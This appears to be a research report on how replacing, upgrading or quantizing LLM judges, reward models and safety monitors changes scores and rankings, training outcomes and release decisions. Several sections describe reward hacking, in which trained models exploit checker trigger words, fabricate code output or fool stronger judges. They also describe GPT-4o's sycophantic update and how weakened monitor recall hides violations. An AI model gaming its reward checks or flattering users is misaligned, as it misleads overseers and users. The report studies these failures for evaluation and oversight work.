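| Gemma 3 (27B) → 4 (31B) | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 (24B) | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 86% | 59% |

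The shifts and separations are in standard deviations of the scores. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which compares how the two versions order each pair of proposals. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means the two versions order 20% of the pairs differently.

Replacing the Qwen judge with a newer version mainly raised the scores, by about half a point on average. The increase was similar on the anchors and the pool. The new version also separated clean proposals from flawed ones more clearly.

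Gemma's average shift on the pool was too small to distinguish from zero, but it combines large changes in opposite directions. On the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3. It was 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third, so no single offset can describe the change.

Gemma 4 is probably a better judge. It scored weak work lower and strong work higher, as one would hope, and its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A change in how a judge ranks proposals can therefore be an improvement. The judge's owner still can't put the old and new scores on one list, because the proposals have moved relative to each other.

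### How much of the turnover is noise

According to the table, if an automated research system keeps the 30% of proposals with the highest scores, replacing the judge would change 37% to 59% of that selection. But the judges ran with some randomness, so scoring the proposals twice with the same version also changes the selection.

Zhang and Yang measured this by running every judge over the pool again. Rerunning the old Qwen version replaced 24% of the top proposals, and rerunning the new one replaced 29%. The old and new figures were 24% and 11% for Gemma, and 38% and 3% for Mistral. Switching from the old version to the new one replaced more of the top proposals than the two reruns did on average, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

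These additions imply total turnovers of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which don't match the table for Gemma and Mistral. The paper's appendix also gives a range of 34–52% for the three replacements. Mistral's turnover means little in any case, because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. At most 7% of the proposals could have scored higher, so most of its top 30% depends on how the researchers broke ties.

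The paper's results on rank agreement are more consistent. In all three cases, τ between versions was lower than τ between two runs of either version. The gap was large for Gemma (0.51, against 0.70 and 0.82) and small for Qwen (0.61, against 0.70 and 0.68). Even Qwen's replacement therefore changed the order somewhat, so a new version can shift the origin and change the order at once.

Mistral 3.2 was much more self-consistent than its predecessor (τ of 0.76 compared with 0.34), but it had nearly stopped distinguishing between proposals. An owner who checked only for consistency would have preferred the newer version.

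### One score for almost everything

Mistral 3.2's written reasons showed no sign of this problem. They were specific to each proposal and shared little wording, and every output had a readable score. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found an average of 8.0 in the clean anchors and 8.75 in the flawed ones. The old version had found more defects in the clean anchors (12.5) than in the flawed ones (11.7). The new version could still tell clean anchors from flawed ones to some extent, but its scores no longer reflected the difference.

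Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, did not help. At three settings, 88% to 90% of the anchors got the same score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered this share to between 50% and 73%. The new version's scores were still much less spread out than the old version's, which the rewording barely affected. The fault therefore depended on the prompt as well as the model, so a prompt that worked well with the old judge may fail with the new one.

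The collapse also depended on the task. Zhang and Yang had the same judges review 48 short Python programs, half with a deliberately inserted bug. Mistral 3.2 gave its most common score only 31% of the time. It separated correct programs from faulty ones almost as well as the old version did (1.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.66). But it was much more lenient, and the average score rose from 5.04 to 6.83.

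The other replacements also behaved differently on code. Qwen showed no clear shift, and its two versions ranked the programs very similarly (τ = 0.88). Gemma again became much better at separating good work from bad. Mistral 3.2 collapsed on proposals but was still usable as a code reviewer, so testing it on only one of these tasks would have given a wrong impression of how it did on the other.

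### Whether the newer version just knows more

A newer judge may score a proposal differently because it knows more about the subject or saw the resulting paper in training. If so, giving the old and new judges the same information should bring their scores closer.

Zhang and Yang tried this with 128 proposals and the Qwen and Gemma judges. Another model extracted five or six neutral facts from each proposal, such as its planned datasets and algorithm, and both versions received the same facts. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16.

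Adding general facts about the research area, which revealed nothing about the proposal, narrowed the gap by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma. The small effect of the real facts therefore probably came from adding text, not from the content of that text.

This does not rule out a difference in relevant knowledge, because the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had verified and so gave neither version much information about what was wrong with a proposal. Lists of defects covered 29% and seemed to narrow Qwen's gap, but a planned repeat with Mistral did not find this effect. Expert-written evidence might work better, but the researchers did not test it.

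The newer judge was also less swayed by false criticism. When the researchers attached another proposal's defects to a clean one, Qwen 3.5 lowered its score by 0.95 points on average, while Qwen 3.6 lowered it by 0.30. A test that compares only scores given without false criticism would miss this improvement, or a decline.

### Newer versions are not always stricter

A new judge is not always harsher than the last, though people sometimes plan as if it will be. The Qwen and Mistral results contradict that assumption, and two commercial pairs that Zhang and Yang tested moved in opposite directions. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash.

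The GPT shift was larger on the pool, at 0.73, than on the anchors. With a pass mark of 6, the two GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the pool. For Gemma, the average shift was smaller on the pool than on the anchors. A deliberately balanced set of clean and flawed items can show that a judge has changed, but it may not show how much the judge has changed on ordinary material.

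The largest shifts come from peer review. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2027, rating each from 1 to 4. A rating of 3 or 4 counts as favouring acceptance. On 22 to 24 papers, the share of favourable ratings was:

| Claude version | Favourable ratings |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
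| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 | 12% |

Human reviewers gave favourable ratings in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. In a larger test on 183 randomly chosen papers, the share of favourable ratings fell by 52 percentage points between the earlier and later Opus versions. It fell by 53 points between two Gemini versions on 60 papers. Repeating the reviews with the same version switched at most five of 24 papers between favourable and unfavourable, so noise can't explain these falls. The share changed much less between OpenAI's models, staying between 0% and 29% in every generation.

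The rating scale makes the shifts look especially large because 473 of the 475 reviews across all twenty models gave a 2 or a 3. A modest increase in strictness can therefore move most papers from one score to the other. When the models estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, the estimates from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same Opus version. The newer version therefore kept much of the old ranking but not all of it.

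The two versions still disagreed when told that about 30% of papers are accepted. Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers favourably, and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%.

The scores alone can't distinguish this from a shifted origin. To find out where the change came from, Guo removed the ratings from both versions' critiques and had each version rate both sets without seeing the papers. Replacing the old critiques with the new ones lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The drop was also 35 points when a GPT model rated the Opus critiques. Rewriting the critiques in neutral language reduced this drop to 24 points, so harsher wording explains only part of it. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6.

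The newer Opus therefore seems both to find more faults and to give a lower rating for the same faults. This conflicts with the assumption that both versions make the same assessments z(x). Zhang and Yang found similar evidence when they used another model to compare the old and new reasons for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. The reasons were the same in substance for 46% of these proposals with Qwen, but only 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. These percentages are rough because no human checked the model's comparisons.

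Switching to a different model family is usually more disruptive than upgrading within one. In 12 such switches among Zhang and Yang's judges, the median τ was 0.30, and 40% to 77% of the top proposals changed. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, a 2026 benchmark built from workplace tasks, stronger judges were generally stricter, and capable judges agreed on which systems were near the top and bottom but agreed less on those in the middle. *EnterpriseClawBench* therefore advises against mixing different judges' scores on one leaderboard.

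### Upgrades that do not improve accuracy

Owners usually accept the disruption because they expect a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests that expectation on two upgrade paths, one through four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and the other through four successive MiniMax releases (M2 to M2.7).

Neighbouring judges were compared on three sets of answer pairs using McNemar's test. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain after correction for the number of tests. Both came from the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved it on a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of those differences was significant even before the correction.

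The largest Qwen3 judge was not always better than the smallest:

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

No judge was best on every dataset, so a new version's rank on a public benchmark is weak evidence about a particular owner's material.

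The MiniMax releases may differ in accuracy even though McNemar's test found no reliable gain. With LLMBar's 419 pairs, if 10% of the verdicts changed between releases, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, so the test would usually miss a real gain of 2 points. The test also doesn't measure churn.

More accurate judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but the newest judge was not the least affected. On LLMBar, swapping the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. M2.7, the latest release, had the highest rate of the MiniMax judges, at 14.7%.

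### Severity and agreement in essay grading

When a judge gives absolute scores, its severity can matter more than its accuracy at ranking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges each grade 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000.

The judges' correlations with human scores were similar, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. On four sets of English essays, trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

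The study included five replacements, and all of them changed severity by more than chance could explain. The table gives the results for the Brazilian essays, with severity as the average difference from the human scores:

| Replacement | Severity | Shift | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
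| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good classes, the second class would score 133 points lower, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

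Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", meaning that severity would shift while agreement with humans stayed the same. Sunkavalli measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five replacements, which refuted the prediction, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive. An owner who tracked weighted kappa would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the larger shifts.

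The table suggests why. Kappa rose when the new version's average moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved further away. Llama went from 30 points above the human scores to 40 below, a shift of 70 points, but its distance from them grew by only 10 and its kappa barely changed. A large shift could therefore fail to show up in kappa whenever a judge goes from too lenient to about equally too strict.

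Correlation was a much worse warning sign, because it ignores a constant offset. It never changed by more than 0.03, and it rose slightly when Sonnet became 133 points harsher. Whether the owner notices a version change therefore depends partly on which measure of agreement they use.

These shifts may not carry over to other material. On the English essays, Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more lenient than 4.5 on average, the opposite of the Brazilian result. Rewording the English instructions also substantially changed which judges were strictest. All the judges ran on Amazon's servers, so Sunkavalli can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that served them.

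### Replacements the owner did not choose

An operator who uses a provider's judge may get a new version without asking for one. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, which scores text and images for harmful content, says the company plans to upgrade the model continuously and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration over time. The model's name in the guide ends in "latest", so the model can change without any change to the operator's code.

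Using a dated model name offers some protection against unannounced changes, but perhaps not full protection. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment in May and June 2026 with the same dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. This is a single case, and a fault in the experiment could also produce exactly zero in every run.

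Providers can also withdraw the old version before the owner has compared it with the new one. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so that judge's scores for the English essays are incomplete. An owner who expects to replace a hosted judge should run it on the anchor set and save the scores while it is still available.

Unannounced updates cause the most trouble when a comparison mixes old and new scores. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) studied the Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. They rescored a public collection of prompts that the service had first scored in 2020 or earlier. The service now labelled 11,676 of the prompts toxic, down from 21,744.

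HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used the same service and kept each model's original toxicity score as it added new models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored outputs for all 37 models, the measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

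## Effects on the models a judge trains and the releases it gates

How much harm a changed verdict does depends on whether it selects an answer, trains a model or gates a release.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N sampling, a changed verdict has no effect unless it changes which answer ranks first. *The Vulnerability Window* tested how often the top answer changes when the Llama 1B reward model is converted to the 4-bit format NF4, which had lowered its benchmark accuracy by just 0.03 points. For each of 1,000 mathematics problems, the 16-bit and 4-bit versions picked the best of the same 64 answers.

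The two versions picked different responses on 50.3% of the problems, or 34.5% without tied top scores. In most of these cases, both responses reached the same final answer with different wording or steps. The final answer differed on 4.5% of problems (7.2% on the harder dataset and 1.8% on the easier one). The 16-bit version was right 0.8 percentage points more often, but the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 1.7, so the two may be equally accurate.

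For a service that shows only the final number, the relevant figure is the 4.5%. The larger figure matters more if people read the whole solution, or if the task is an essay with no single right answer, because a different pick then changes what they read.

The researchers repeated the test on five other combinations of model and quantizer:

| Reward model and quantizer | Benchmark accuracy lost (points) | Benchmark churn | Different picks, without ties | Different final answers |
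|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B, NF4 | 0.60 | 3.0% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| GRM 2B, round-to-nearest | 0.84 | 5.0% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 1B, NF4 | 0.03 | 4.0% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 1B, GPTQ | 4.22 | 9.2% | 42.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, NF4 | 2.08 | 6.8% | 47.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, round-to-nearest | 4.96 | 12.3% | 65.7% | 9.6% |

Benchmark churn ranked the six by changed picks somewhat better than lost accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77, so the researchers recommend screening on churn. Churn is probably the better guide, but the evidence is thin because there are only six cases and the gap between the correlations comes entirely from one of them, the Llama 1B model under NF4. It had the third-fewest changed picks, but churn ranked it second-fewest and lost accuracy ranked it fewest. Both measures wrongly ranked it as changing fewer picks than GRM under round-to-nearest.

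None of the six showed a clear loss of correct answers when choosing from 64. The largest estimated loss was 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.8, which is consistent with either real harm or none. Replacing a judge can also change a large share of what is selected, as it did with the research proposals in the previous section.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Harm is easier to detect when the wrong answers are tempting. The researchers had a 7B model write three persuasive wrong solutions to each of 1,260 mathematics problems, and put them beside one correct solution. A reward model was "fooled" if it ranked a wrong solution first. For two judges, the researchers instead counted each comparison between the correct solution and a wrong one. The table shows how many outcomes got worse and better after quantization:

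| Overseers | Round-to-nearest: worse, better | NF4: worse, better |
|---|---|---|
| Four Skywork reward models, 0.6B to 3B | 146, 54 | 73, 35 |
| Two GRM reward models | 51, 31 | 13, 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 64, 44 | 73, 35 |
| Mistral-7B judge | 66, 140 | 61, 125 |

NF4 quantization made the Skywork models easier to fool and the GRM models harder. The two judges also moved in opposite directions. Whether NF4 helps or harms evidently depends on the model, so a result from one family doesn't predict the result for another.

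Even the 146 to 54 split comes mostly from the two Qwen3 models, which account for 106 of the 146 losses. The smallest was fooled 10.5% of the time after quantization, up from 5.9%. The paper's introduction says round-to-nearest makes every Skywork model below 8B easier to fool, but the two Llama models split 26 to 17 and 14 to 12, which could easily be chance, and an 8B model barely changed.

The effect of quantization disappeared with a stronger attacker, when a 32B model wrote the wrong solutions and the researchers kept only the most attractive ones. They attribute this to those solutions already beating the correct one at 16 bits. Under the noise model from the section on quantization, rounding matters only when the scores are close.

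### Why training finds a judge's biases

Reinforcement learning can turn a judge's slight preference into a consistent pattern in the model's answers, because it changes what the model writes. Best-of-N can only choose among answers a model has already written.

The usual training objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, has a known solution. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

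π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose an update makes a judge score answers with headings 0.2 higher than equally good answers without them. This multiplies the odds that the trained model uses headings by exp(0.2/β). If β is 0.05, the factor is about 55, and a model that used headings in 10% of its answers would use them in about 86%. If β is 0.2, the share rises only to 23%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same process for biases in human ratings, and notes that the size of the effect in real systems has not yet been measured.

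Random errors are different because no habit earns more of them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, with its mistakes unrelated to anything else in the answer. Then

average reward = 0.1 + 0.8 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

Youden's J is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When J is 0.8, the average reward advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is 20% smaller than with a perfect judge. Theory predicts that the model learns more slowly when J is positive but below 1, doesn't learn when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative.

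*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But tolerance varies a lot, and a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

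A quantized judge makes the same error each time it scores a given text, so training could still exploit these errors if they happen to favour some common feature of answers. Fine-tuning, distilling or replacing the judge seems more likely to add this kind of bias, such as a student model's preference for its teacher's style.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an otherwise perfect checker with one deliberate fault at a time.

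When a checker rejected right answers in a particular format, the model being trained stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as usual. Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all the wrong answers. As a result, almost every answer earned full reward and the model stopped improving.

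Other checkers accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When it was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much reward the trigger earned. When the trigger word earned a reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of damage. A checker that made very few mistakes at first could still cause a collapse, and in one comparison, a fault with a lower error rate did more damage than a broader version of the same fault.

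These faults are artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real judges. One judge tended to accept phrases that merely introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Another caused five of ten training runs to collapse, mostly into empty answers.

Some of the studies in the survey bear on decisions to use a cheaper judge:

- A 4B verifier took a model to a best reward of 0.704, while a 30B verifier took it to 0.871.
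- Judges at or below 81% accuracy left a model worse than it started, while judges at or above 92% improved it.
- Models learned to exploit judges that did not reason, whatever the judge's size. With judges that did reason, the trained models fooled the stronger judge used to check the results.
- Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend.

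Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a judge for training. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A checklist judge trained better models than reward models with higher benchmark scores did.

### Reward over-optimization

Optimizing a policy too hard against an imperfect reward can make the policy worse, which is called reward over-optimization. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used one fixed reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. A policy's score from the fixed model rose roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell. This happens because optimization concentrates on the answers a reward model overrates the most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)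 points out that this can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from legal reasoning. During training, the reward for surface features of the answers rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the older result to include the amount of preference data. With M comparisons in the reward model's training set and a KL limit of K, the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

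√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization brings no further real improvement and risks over-optimization. The formula closely fit the paper's experiments, which used a 70B-parameter reward model as the standard and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters. Ignoring constants, cutting M, the number of comparisons in the training data, from 300,000 to 30,000 lowers log M from 12.6 to 10.3 and the possible improvement by about 10%. An owner who replaces a reward model with one trained on less data should therefore expect to stop optimizing sooner. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so the formula is better for rough planning than for setting an exact limit.

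### Margins and harmless mistakes

A reward model can also be a poor teacher without ranking anything wrongly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training slows down when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(variance of the rewards)^(−1/3)

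Halving every margin cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises this minimum by a factor of about 1.6. So a perfectly accurate reward model with tiny margins can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one with wide margins.

Quantization can shrink the margins between scores, but shrinking them all by the same proportion may not matter much, because many training methods rescale the rewards. GRPO, a common one, subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same question and divides by their standard deviation. Rescaling can't help when every answer gets the same score, because there is no difference to learn from. A judge like Mistral 3.2, which gives research proposals nearly identical scores, would waste much of a training run.

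Some of a judge's mistakes don't harm the model it trains. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong reward for an answer has almost no effect on training if the policy hardly ever writes that answer. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, by keeping the policy from converging on it. Ranking accuracy counts all these mistakes equally. When the researchers weighted mistakes by their likely harm, the resulting measure usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

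A judge update affects a training run most when it changes verdicts on answers the policy often writes. Two updates with the same churn could therefore have very different effects on the same run. A benchmark made from other models' answers may contain few of the answers the policy often writes.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a changed reward affecting a publicly released model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern known as sycophancy.

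OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the choice and weighting of these signals affects the resulting model. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

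Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.4 higher on user ratings. The frank answer wins on the primary signal alone. If the two are weighted equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.05, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch because the other results were positive. The user trial was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, and people who enjoy flattery will rate it well in both.

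The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

The thumbs-up signal may have been only part of the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

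### Violation rates and release decisions

When an overseer gates a release, a changed error rate can look like a change in the model under test. Let p be the true share of a model's outputs that break a rule. The monitor flags some of these and some harmless outputs too, so the rate it reports is

reported rate = p · recall + (1 − p) · false positive rate

Suppose p is 4%. The old monitor has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. An update lowers these to 60% and 0.5%:

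- Old monitor: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 5.5%
- New monitor: 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.005 = 2.9%

The reported rate has almost halved, although the model hasn't changed. A developer whose limit is 3% would have blocked it before the update and would release it now. Suppose the next model breaks the rule twice as often, on 8% of its outputs. The new monitor reports 5.3%, so a chart spanning the update shows a slight improvement over the original 5.5%. A 30-point loss of recall is plausible, given how much recall guard models lost on long inputs.

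If the owner knows the monitor's error rates, solving the equation for p recovers the true rate:

p = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges. Here it gives 4% for both monitors:

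- Old monitor: (5.52 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 4%
- New monitor: (2.88 − 0.5) / (60 − 0.5) = 4%

Small errors in the false positive rate matter a great deal when violations are rare. Mistaking the new monitor's rate of 0.5% for 1% would lower the corrected estimate to 3.2%, while overstating its recall by 7 points would lower the estimate only to 3.6%.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of what users see. If 0.1% of views break a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate. As a rule of thumb, they suggest applying the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Both monitors in the example exceed that threshold.

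### Out-of-date error rates

Correcting with old error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the developer updates the monitor but keeps the old recall and false positive rate in the formula:

(2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 1%

The true rate is 4%, the uncorrected estimate is 2.9%, and the "corrected" estimate is 1%. If the true rate were 2%, the same wrong error rates would produce a negative estimate. Software often replaces negative estimates with zero, which hides a sign that the error rates are wrong.

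The error rates can go out of date even when the monitor stays the same, because they depend partly on the model it checks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Dobi and colleagues therefore keep estimating the error rates from human labels on a random part of each day's sample.

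*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly borrowed error rates can distort a comparison. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
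|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the correction with the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence, and the result was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. The formula divides by J, which is small for a weak judge, so it magnifies any mismatch between the assumed error rates and the actual ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

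PPI++ starts from the accuracy on a sample with human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It was the only method to put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at three times its true size. On mathematics questions, where the judge did better and the two models were almost tied, PPI++ came close to the true difference, while the shared correction again put Qwen ahead with too much confidence.

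Some developers treat the corrected figure as secondary for this reason. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a judge that flags too much. Its main results are the violations that software can confirm and an uncorrected estimate that adds the judge's flags to them. It also reports the corrected rate as a check.

A judge can report no violations even when there are many. If its recall on individual items is known, the report still limits how high the true rate is likely to be. With 20% recall, for example, no flags in 1,000 independent items would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge in a live transaction system that caught only about 20% of the kinds of failure people had identified, and that flagged nothing in one set of conversations. Recall was measured over kinds of failure and not over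 individual turns, so this calculation wasn't possible, and the absence of flags could not rule out a serious problem. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero gives no information about the true rate, which is too strong when recall on individual items is known.

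## Testing a changed judge before it is used

A regression test runs the old and changed overseers on the same items before the changed one goes into use. The owner needs the results to see which verdicts changed and to decide whether the changes are tolerable and what to do if they aren't.

### Fixing the limits first

The owner should write down the limits before looking at any results, because a 3-point loss of recall is easy to excuse once the new version is running and saving money.

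Medical device regulators have a formal version of this practice. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely effects. After the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

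The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the methods part of a plan should include representative test data that the developers can't see in advance, acceptance criteria, a statistical plan, and a check that the change hasn't worsened anything it was supposed to leave alone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has since published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document gives principles for regulators to consider when writing their own rules.

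These rules are for medical devices, but an owner can borrow the format. For a guard model going from 16 bits to 4, the description might be a single line: same weights, prompt and threshold, NF4 format, inputs up to 8,000 tokens. The methods would list the test items and the limits, such as recall falling by at most 2 points in any language and the false positive rate rising by at most 0.2 points. The last part would list the people and systems that rely on the guard and describe what happens to them if it misses more of what it should catch.

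### Testing the exact version that will be used

A judge's verdict depends on its weights, prompt, numerical precision, serving software and sampling settings, and on the length of the input. The owner should test the combination that will be used, because results for one combination may not hold for another.

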